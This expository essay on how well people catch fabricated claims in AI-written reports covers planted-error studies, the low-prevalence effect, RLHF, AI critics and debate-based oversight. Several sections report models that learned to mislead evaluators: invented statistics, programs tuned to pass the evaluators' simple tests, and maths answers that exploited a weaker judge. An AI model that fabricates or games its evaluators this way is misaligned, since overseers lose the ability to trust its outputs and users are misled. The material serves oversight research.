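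None of these experiments used a long document written by an AI system, and nearly all presented isolated statements one at a time. They don't show whether rereading such a document makes people catch fewer fabrications, or whether several familiar, accurate claims that fit together make a fabrication among them more believable. Researchers could test the first question fairly simply by giving two groups the same 40-claim report to check, letting one group read it the day before, and counting the fabrications each group finds.

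## Do experts catch the false claim when they look straight at it?

A reader who picks a fabricated claim to check still has to recognise that it is false. Researchers can measure how often readers do this by planting errors in a text and counting how many they find. The catch rate of 0.6 in the earlier calculations was an assumption, but the experiment most like the 40-claim report gives a similar figure.

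### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each of whom had published at least one first-author paper in their area. They proposed six research questions from their own speciality, and AI agents wrote deep research reports in response. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test covered 15 reports, so there were presumably only five students.

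The team drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring those that mattered most to the argument and those that an automated verifier had doubted. The students judged whether the scientific literature supported each claim, without seeing any AI system's verdict. About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims whose answers the team already knew. The students knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which claims these were.

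To make false test claims, the team altered real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes that AI agents had made in a pilot study. The changes were small:

- One sentence credited a 2025 paper with a finding about antibiotic resistance genes in soil and a 2012 paper with another. The team swapped the two papers.
- Another sentence put the frequency of resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The team changed this to one in 300.
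- A third reported that perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores in 245 Duolingo learners, although motivation and age also played roles. In the altered version, perseverance was the primary factor and the other two had little influence.

Checking that the sources exist would not catch any of these errors. The true test claims were sentences that explicitly cited a source and made a narrow point, such as a single statistic, and the team confirmed that the cited source supported each one.

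The students judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. That figure combines rejecting false claims with accepting true ones, so it isn't a catch rate. The team aimed for four false claims to every true one and ended up with 120 false and 23 true. A student who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

Huang and colleagues don't report results separately for true and false claims, but their totals give a range for the catch rate. A score of 60.8% on 143 claims means 87 correct answers. If the students accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. The actual rate is probably near the lower end, because the team deliberately chose true claims that were easy to confirm. If the students accepted nine out of ten of those, they caught about 55% of the false claims.

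The experts' low score was probably not due to an unfair test. About a month after the main study, they saw the test claims again, with an explanation of how the team had made them, and agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts. The evidence was also available, since their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they weighed arguments from automated verifiers. They had missed many errors the first time, despite reporting high confidence.

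The work was slow. Huang and colleagues report more than 400 hours of expert effort, about two-thirds of it in the first round, which suggests an average of very roughly 15 to 25 minutes per claim. At that pace, checking five claims takes one to two hours and checking all 40 takes 10 to 17. An expert who catches 53% to 73% of the fabrications they check would miss both fabrications in the example report 83% to 87% of the time after checking five random claims, and 8% to 22% of the time after checking all 40.

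There were so few experts that another group could easily do better or worse, and the reports came from 2025 systems. But most of the conditions favoured the checkers, who knew the subject, had chosen the reports themselves and expected to be tested.

### A reviewer with the facts at hand

The reviewer in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) did not have to search for the evidence, which had been part of the students' difficulty. An AI system rewrote fictional résumés to suit specific job ads, and the reviewer corrected each new version against a sheet listing every claim in the original. The reviewer worked in a fixed order (numbers, credentials, qualifiers, skills and so on) and limited sessions to about two and a half hours to avoid fatigue. A language model from a different company then checked the versions from before and after review for unsupported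 claims.

Of the 60 rewritten résumés, 58 contained at least one fabrication before review, and 44 of those still did afterwards. The review also added a fabrication to one of the two clean résumés. The results differed a lot by type.

| Type of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Credential, tool or experience on a list of items the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
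| Real claim altered, such as an inflated role | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claim with no basis in the original | 244 | 111 | 55% |

Takano was the only reviewer, so the study can't show how much reviewers differ. Takano also approved one of the 60 résumés without making the edits it needed, and that mistake remains in the results.

The removal rate also only approximates the catch rate, because some of the surviving "fabrications" were embellishments that a reasonable reviewer might notice and allow, and because the model that counted them made mistakes. Takano compared the model's verdicts with a blind human judgement of 20 outputs, and they agreed on 17. All three disagreements concerned borderline embellishments. On re-examination, the model was wrong twice and the human once.

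One result suggests that reviewers catch more false claims when they check for specific items. Nearly every advertisement asked for something specific that the candidate lacked, such as a particular certificate. Before review, 47% of the résumés implied that the candidate had it. After review, only one in 57 did. Takano thinks this improved because the last step in the checking order was to go through the advertisement's requirements one by one. The same reviewer let nearly half of the miscellaneous inventions through.

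### Subtle errors and blatant ones

The difference between subtle and blatant fabrications was already clear in an experiment with much older AI text. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each everyday question, one truthful, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. When the question was what colour the sun appears from space, the answers were white, "a pale violet hue" and a neon green that space agencies had supposedly kept secret. The 419 participants, who had no special training, each rated the accuracy of 18 answers.

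Participants detected 53% of the major fabrications but only 29% of the minor ones. Half of the participants saw a warning that answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised detection of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%, without making people rate truthful answers as less accurate. People typically finished the survey in about 16 minutes, so these figures describe quick judgements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who reviewed the recorded steps of an AI agent similarly missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

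Current models rarely produce anything like the neon-green sun. In Takano's supplementary test, a newer model put unsupported claims in 18 of 20 résumés but invented no identities. The older model had invented identities in only about one résumé in ten, so finding none in 20 could be luck. But if the most blatant errors disappear first as models improve, the remaining fabrications will be harder to catch on average, and catch rates from older experiments will be too optimistic.

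### Errors planted for peer reviewers

Editors at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, ran a much larger test of experts long before chatbots. They planted nine major errors in each of three reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the journal asked 607 of its reviewers to take part. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.6 to 3.0 out of nine, or 29% to 33%.

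Reviewers differed a good deal in how many errors they caught. If all of them had been equally likely to spot each error, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors. The actual standard deviation for the paper with the lowest average was 1.9, so some reviewers must have been much more thorough or skilful than others. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* cites several experiments in which even the best reviewers missed some of the planted errors and some reviewers found none.

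Unlike fact-checkers, peer reviewers assess a whole paper, including whether it is interesting and well designed, and may not mention every flaw they notice. These reviewers also had no list of claims to check. Their results are therefore a better guide to how experts perform when they read an AI report and give a general opinion than when they look up each claim.

The last column of the next table gives the chance that each kind of checker would examine a whole report and still miss both of its fabrications, assuming the checker's mistakes on the two are independent.

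| Checkers | False claims caught | Chance of missing both of two fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students in their own fields (Huang and colleagues) | 53% to 73% | 8% to 22% |
| One reviewer with a list of the facts, dropped qualifiers and miscellaneous inventions (Takano) | 55% | 21% |
| Peer reviewers of medical trials | 29% to 33% | 44% to 51% |
| Untrained readers, major fabrications (Nahar and colleagues) | 53% | 22% |
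| Untrained readers, minor fabrications (Nahar and colleagues) | 29% | 51% |

The studies used different texts and errors, so we can't use the table to rank the checkers. Untrained readers caught about as many neon-green suns as PhD students caught altered statistics, but those are very different tasks.

### Clinicians reviewing an AI system's work

Doctors often know enough about a patient to recognise a false statement at once. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One case is far too few to estimate how often doctors catch fabrications, but the result fits Takano's finding that reviewers tend to catch blatant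 ones.

Specialists did much worse when an AI system's judgement competed with their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on a standard scale, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

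| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were looking directly at the mammogram, yet even the most experienced gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions served much like a clean spot-check, but every group saw them, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed. Rating a mammogram also takes judgement, so a reader may reasonably defer to a system that seems good at it, while someone checking a number against its source has less reason to defer.

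### People miss more targets when targets are rare

False claims were common in most of these experiments. In *DeepFact*, 19% of the claims the students examined were planted errors, and 27% of the rest turned out to be unsupported, so about 40% were wrong. The fabrication rate is 5% in the example report and even lower in the best current systems.

People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the best-known figures. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

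Even trained experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped mammograms into the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases involved cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers than six of them did in a laboratory session where cancer was common. None reported noticing that any case had been added. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport security officers and for drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

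*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well a searcher can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the searcher needs before reporting a target. Past research consistently finds that rarity mainly raises the criterion and leaves sensitivity about the same. In a leading account, people also give up each search sooner when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some misses come from habit, because people who answer "absent" over and over begin to do so too quickly.

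Raising the criterion can be perfectly sensible. Suppose that each claim gives a checker a certain feeling of suspicion, which varies from claim to claim along a bell curve, and that false claims score two standard deviations higher on average than true ones. The checker calls a claim false if its score passes some cutoff. If p is the share of claims that are false, the cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

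1 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 2

standard deviations above the average for true claims. The table shows what happens to a checker who always uses this cutoff.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The checker can tell true claims from false ones equally well in every row. When 5% of claims are false, the checker who makes the fewest mistakes overall misses two-thirds of the fabrications, because a lower cutoff for rejecting claims would reject too many true ones. Judging by Wolfe's figures, real searchers shift their cutoff less than this.

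Making the fewest mistakes is the wrong goal for most readers, since checking a true claim they wrongly doubted takes a few minutes, while accepting a fabricated drug dose could injure someone. If missing a false claim is 19 times as bad as doubting a true one, the best cutoff when 5% of claims are false is the one in the first row, and the checker catches 84% of the false claims. But only about a fifth of the claims they flag will be false, and it takes discipline to keep investigating when most flagged claims turn out to be true. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same problem in software. When 2% of references were fabricated, only about 16% of the best independent verifier's flags were correct.

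### Does the effect apply to text?

The low-prevalence studies above used images, and reading a report differs from searching an X-ray. The task closest to checking a document is comparing a face with the photograph on an identity card. In the first experiment in *You shall not pass*, either 20% or 80% of the cards were fake, and people made more errors on whichever kind was rarer. Far fewer than 20% of cards at a real checkpoint are fake, so the researchers think their results understate the problem. *When experience does not promote expertise* finds that security professionals also miss rare fake IDs.

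There is also some evidence from text. In Orchinik's news-feed experiments, described earlier, people who had seen mostly true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true. Participants judged the headlines by how they sounded, so the result applies more to a reader's first impression than to a careful comparison with sources.

The effect seems to depend on feedback. In several tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, people raised their criterion only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, the change was small or in the opposite direction. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues, people sorting dots by colour began to call some purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer. A checker who never learns the right answers might similarly start to treat loose wording as fabrication as real fabrications become rarer.

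Someone who looks up claims in an AI report gets a kind of feedback, because most checks end with a source that confirms the claim. Missed fabrications also feel like confirmations, so false claims seem even rarer than they are. Many readers have also heard that current models are usually right. Feedback appears to work largely by teaching people how rare targets are, so checkers of AI text probably become less vigilant, but none of these studies varied the share of false claims in a long document and measured the catch rate.

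### What happens as models make fewer errors

Better models still leave readers with fewer undetected errors, even if checkers become less vigilant. By Wolfe's figures, people searching 1,000 images miss 35 targets when half of the images contain one, but only 3 when 1% do. The number of missed targets falls by a factor of about 12, while the number of targets falls by a factor of 50.

The value of checking falls faster than the error rate. Suppose a company's staff spend 20 minutes checking each claim in 1,000 reports of 40 claims each. With an older model, 5% of claims are false and the staff catch 60% of them. With a newer model, 1% are false and the staff catch 40% of them, a catch rate chosen for illustration.

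| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2,000 | 400 |
| Caught | 1,200 | 160 |
| Missed | 800 | 240 |
| Hours of checking per false claim caught | 11 | 83 |

The newer model's reports are better before and after checking. But a checker now works for two weeks to find one fabrication, and a manager who sees so few results may well stop paying for the checks even though 400 false claims remain in the reports.

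The lower catch rate also makes a check that finds no errors less reassuring. If someone checks all 40 claims in a report with two fabrications, the chance of missing both rises from 16% to 36%.

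## What do experiments on overseeing capable AI show?

Companies that train language models also depend on human raters to check the models' answers. Training then leads the model to give more of the kinds of answers the raters liked. If the raters overlook a fabrication, training does nothing to discourage it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided.

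Outputs that mix true and fabricated claims are hard for these methods because the flaw is small and the rest of the text is good. A rater who gives a single verdict on a 40-claim report with two fabrications will usually find the report useful and approve all of it, including the fabrications.

### Training on human approval

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The training measures whether a person would probably approve of an answer, not whether the answer is true.

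This can reward fabrication. Suppose raters approve 60% of answers that admit the evidence is thin. They approve 80% of answers with an invented statistic when they miss the invention, and none when they notice it. Inventing the statistic then earns more approval unless raters notice it more than 25% of the time. A rater who checks five of 40 claims at random, and catches 60% of the invented claims she checks, will notice it 7.5% of the time. The fabricating model therefore gets 74% approval, compared with 60% for the honest one, so training favours fabrication although nobody intended it.

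*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. On one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators were 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. The models were Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, both small and now very old.

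For the reading task, the team trained one version with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The table shows how evaluators judged the models before and after RLHF.

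| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. Evaluators caught 30% to 52% of wrong answers, down from 53% to 70%. They were trying no less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

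Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics showing economic gains, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained models also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which made judging harder even for evaluators who checked the passage.

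The programming results are closer to spot-checking, because a test runs a program on one input, much as a spot-check examines one claim. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. Training had improved the program on the simple cases people check but made it worse overall. Wen and colleagues note that developers usually discover a bad model by spot-checking a few examples, and warn that this may fail here because the same outputs can mislead developers too.

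### A dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the training set-up caused much of the effect. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. In their reproduction, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

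Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward, with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found almost no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions for the programming model, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human evaluations.

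A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes the original team's reply. The team says that many companies also have to shorten texts during training, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate human raters who have no time to read long sources.

The critique doesn't undermine the human measurements, since evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models. But it makes the experiment poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. A model that can find the right answer can earn approval by giving it. The risk is greatest when the model lacks the information to answer and the rater doesn't open the source, and both conditions are likely to hold for an obscure claim in a long report. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on the correct answers misled people far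 less often, which is consistent with both sides' accounts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to give a false impression) also became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks.

### Critics that point out flaws

One remedy is to have a model look for flaws in an output and describe them to the human checker. This *critique* helps if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Someone may read a summary twice without noticing an important omission, but can confirm it quickly after reading the critique.

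Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained early OpenAI language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When other people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, those who saw critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often than those who did not.

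Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But there were also signs that models could detect that a summary was flawed without being able to explain why. The set-up also required the model to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, which encourages it to invent flaws.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT then learned from human ratings of its critiques, and the contractors' descriptions helped the raters tell which critiques had found the inserted bug.

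CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Ordinary ChatGPT, given a suitable prompt, also caught more than the reviewers did. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, rather than inserted ones, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

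But the critics also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that listed more problems was more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques deleted many of its comments. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone and contained fewer spurious complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than people's.

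The team also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor, because the critic had picked out the doubtful answers and the reviewer could read its case against them.

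Even an unreliable critic could greatly help a reader who has time for only five checks. Suppose it flags 70% of fabrications and 10% of accurate claims. In the 40-claim report, it would flag five claims on average. A reader who checks every flagged claim with a catch rate of 0.6 has a 66% chance of catching at least one of the two fabrications, compared with 15% for five random checks. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the reader keeps investigating flags carefully even though most are false alarms.

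### How debate narrows a search to one claim

A critic rewarded for sounding helpful may exaggerate, with no opponent to challenge it. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's false statements. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

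Suppose one AI has written the 40-claim report on the blood-pressure drug, and a second AI earns a reward if it convinces the judge that the report contains a false claim. A debate might go as follows:

1. The opponent reads all 40 claims and contests the one that the trial found fewer strokes among patients who took the drug.
2. The author defends the claim by citing the trial's published results.
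3. The opponent replies that the trial never measured strokes, and names the page that lists everything it did measure.
4. The judge opens that page and looks for strokes.

The judge hasn't had to read the other 39 claims or even the rest of the trial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A dispute over a large code change narrows to one function, then to one step in it, and finally to the version of a software library that a company is running, which a person can look up.

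The judge's chance of success now depends on two probabilities. One, d, is the chance that the opponent contests a false claim if there is one. The other, j, is the chance that the judge rules correctly on the contested claim. A report with fabrications is rejected with probability

dj + (1 − d)(1 − j)

The second term covers an accurate claim that the opponent contests and the judge wrongly rejects. The formula doesn't include the number of claims, although a longer report may make the opponent's search harder.

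If d is 90% and j is 70%, the judge rejects a flawed report 66% of the time, but also rejects a flawless one 30% of the time. If the report starts with a 50% chance of being free of fabrications, a ruling in its favour raises that chance to 67%. Five clean random checks raised it only to 57%, and matching the debate would take about 12 clean checks, done without mistakes. If j is 90%, a favourable ruling raises the chance to 83%, which would take about 22 clean checks.

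A single debate settles one claim, so it may miss the second fabrication. That matters less in training, where losing the debate penalises the whole report, which discourages fabrication in general. A reader who wants to use the other 39 claims would need more rounds, with the opponent contesting a new claim in each.

### Early experiments on debate

Researchers first tested whether debate helps judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate multiple-choice questions about long passages before human judges, in one or two turns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

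Later experiments were more encouraging when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that strong human debaters helped judges, but GPT-4 debaters did not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no such private text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

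Most of these studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whichever answer they defended. Persuasiveness helped judges only when an opponent could respond. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge facing a consultant.

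### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Two recent experiments used newer models to test whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims about the disease before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or one consultant. In both formats, GPT-4o could cite reference sources and participants could question it. There were 448 sessions in each format, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

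*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant judged one pair of opposing statements before and after a debate in which each side took three short turns. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. The debaters knew more than the participants but had no private source. The team ran five experiments with 507 people in all.

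| Subject and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known technologies, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known technologies, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Little-known technologies, debate followed by a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy did not. But the judges were choosing between two options, so random guessing would score 50%. A score of 57.6% is not much better. The debate group in the second experiment also started ten points behind the consultancy group. With only about 100 people per experiment, the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 points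 among sceptics, but the 5-point advantage was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions show what can happen when a judge's only help is one persuasive system. Judges reached the correct answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after facing a consultant that argued against it.

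Replacing the human judge with a model gave mixed results. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These experiments measure j, the judge's accuracy on a contested claim, and suggest that human judges are right about 60% to 70% of the time on hard questions. They provide little evidence about d, because the experimenters chose the disputed claims and made sure that one side was false. In a report, an opponent can use a fabrication only if they can find it among the accurate claims. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

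### Training with an opponent

Debate could also change what models learn to write. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and rewarded those it judged correct. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

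In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and gained whatever reward the solver lost. The reliability of the judge's verdicts held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the training used the true answers. It then stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

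In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, though a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs. They believe critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The invented bugs in CriticGPT's reviews were an early version of the same problem.

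Oversight generally gets harder as the gap in ability between overseer and AI widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the AI grew stronger.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate assumes that an opponent who knows a conclusion is wrong can also point to the mistake. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments with human debaters in which the opponent often couldn't do this. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a fatal error without either side knowing where it was. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

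In one simple example, two debaters argue about a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody can find them. The dishonest debater claims it has none, and splits the claim into two parts: there are no factors below some value X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. If they guess, the dishonest debater splits that part in two as well, and so on.

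The debaters had the same problem with physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. To build such an argument, a debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that would support their answer and is about 50% likely to be true even if the answer is wrong. After enough steps, the argument probably contains a false subclaim, but the debater may not know which one.

Barnes and Christiano point out that in such an argument, a step the judge checks is almost always correct. The judge is therefore back to spot-checking. If one of 40 steps is false and the opponent can only guess which, the opponent picks it 2.5% of the time. Five rulings find it 12.5% of the time, the same rate as five random checks of a 40-claim report with one fabrication. The judge can't simply trust the opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say this about a sound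 argument.

An invented reference is much easier to contest, because the opponent can name it and the judge can search for the title. The objection applies more to conclusions built from many uncertain steps, such as a forecast that combines 40 estimates. Each estimate might look reasonable even if the forecast is badly wrong. McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate a similar case, bugs spread across many lines of code.

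### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. One AI, the *prover*, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

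The prover earns points for correctly predicting whether the estimator's estimates are too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose exactly one of 40 subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 1 in 40 chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 2.5 percentage points and the prover gains very little. If the prover hides the error in the same way in the next round, the estimate will be off by at most 1 in 1,600. The estimator can still reject the conclusion, because its estimates allow for one false subclaim among the 40.

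In practice the prover could use only a few subclaims at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The proof also assumes that the two AIs have similar knowledge. If the prover can locate a flaw that the estimator can't, the guarantee fails.

This method may also reject sound arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

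Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a conclusion needs all 40 of its steps to be true, ρ is 40, and a doubt of 2.5% about each step could overturn it. The method takes much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

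*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that gives a shorter account of the method, explains that an argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports it. It is an open question whether most true conclusions have such evidence. A report that cites 30 independent trials may have enough, but a legal argument that depends on a single precedent does not. Barnes replied that the work was impressive but did not solve her original examples. Irving agreed that the problem remains and added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

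## Do citations, searches and explanations help the checker?

Readers of an AI report usually have its citations, a search engine, and perhaps a chatbot that will explain whether a claim is right, but few have a second AI arguing against the report.

### What a citation can confirm

A checker who looks quickly at a source tends to merge three questions: whether it exists, whether it contains what the report attributes to it, and whether it is right. The blood-pressure report cites a source that does not exist (Harmon and Lee) and a real trial as evidence about strokes, which the trial never measured. A real source can also contain the claim and be wrong. For example, the drug's manufacturer could wrongly promise fewer strokes in a press release.

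*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined cited reports that 14 models wrote on research questions. A program opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
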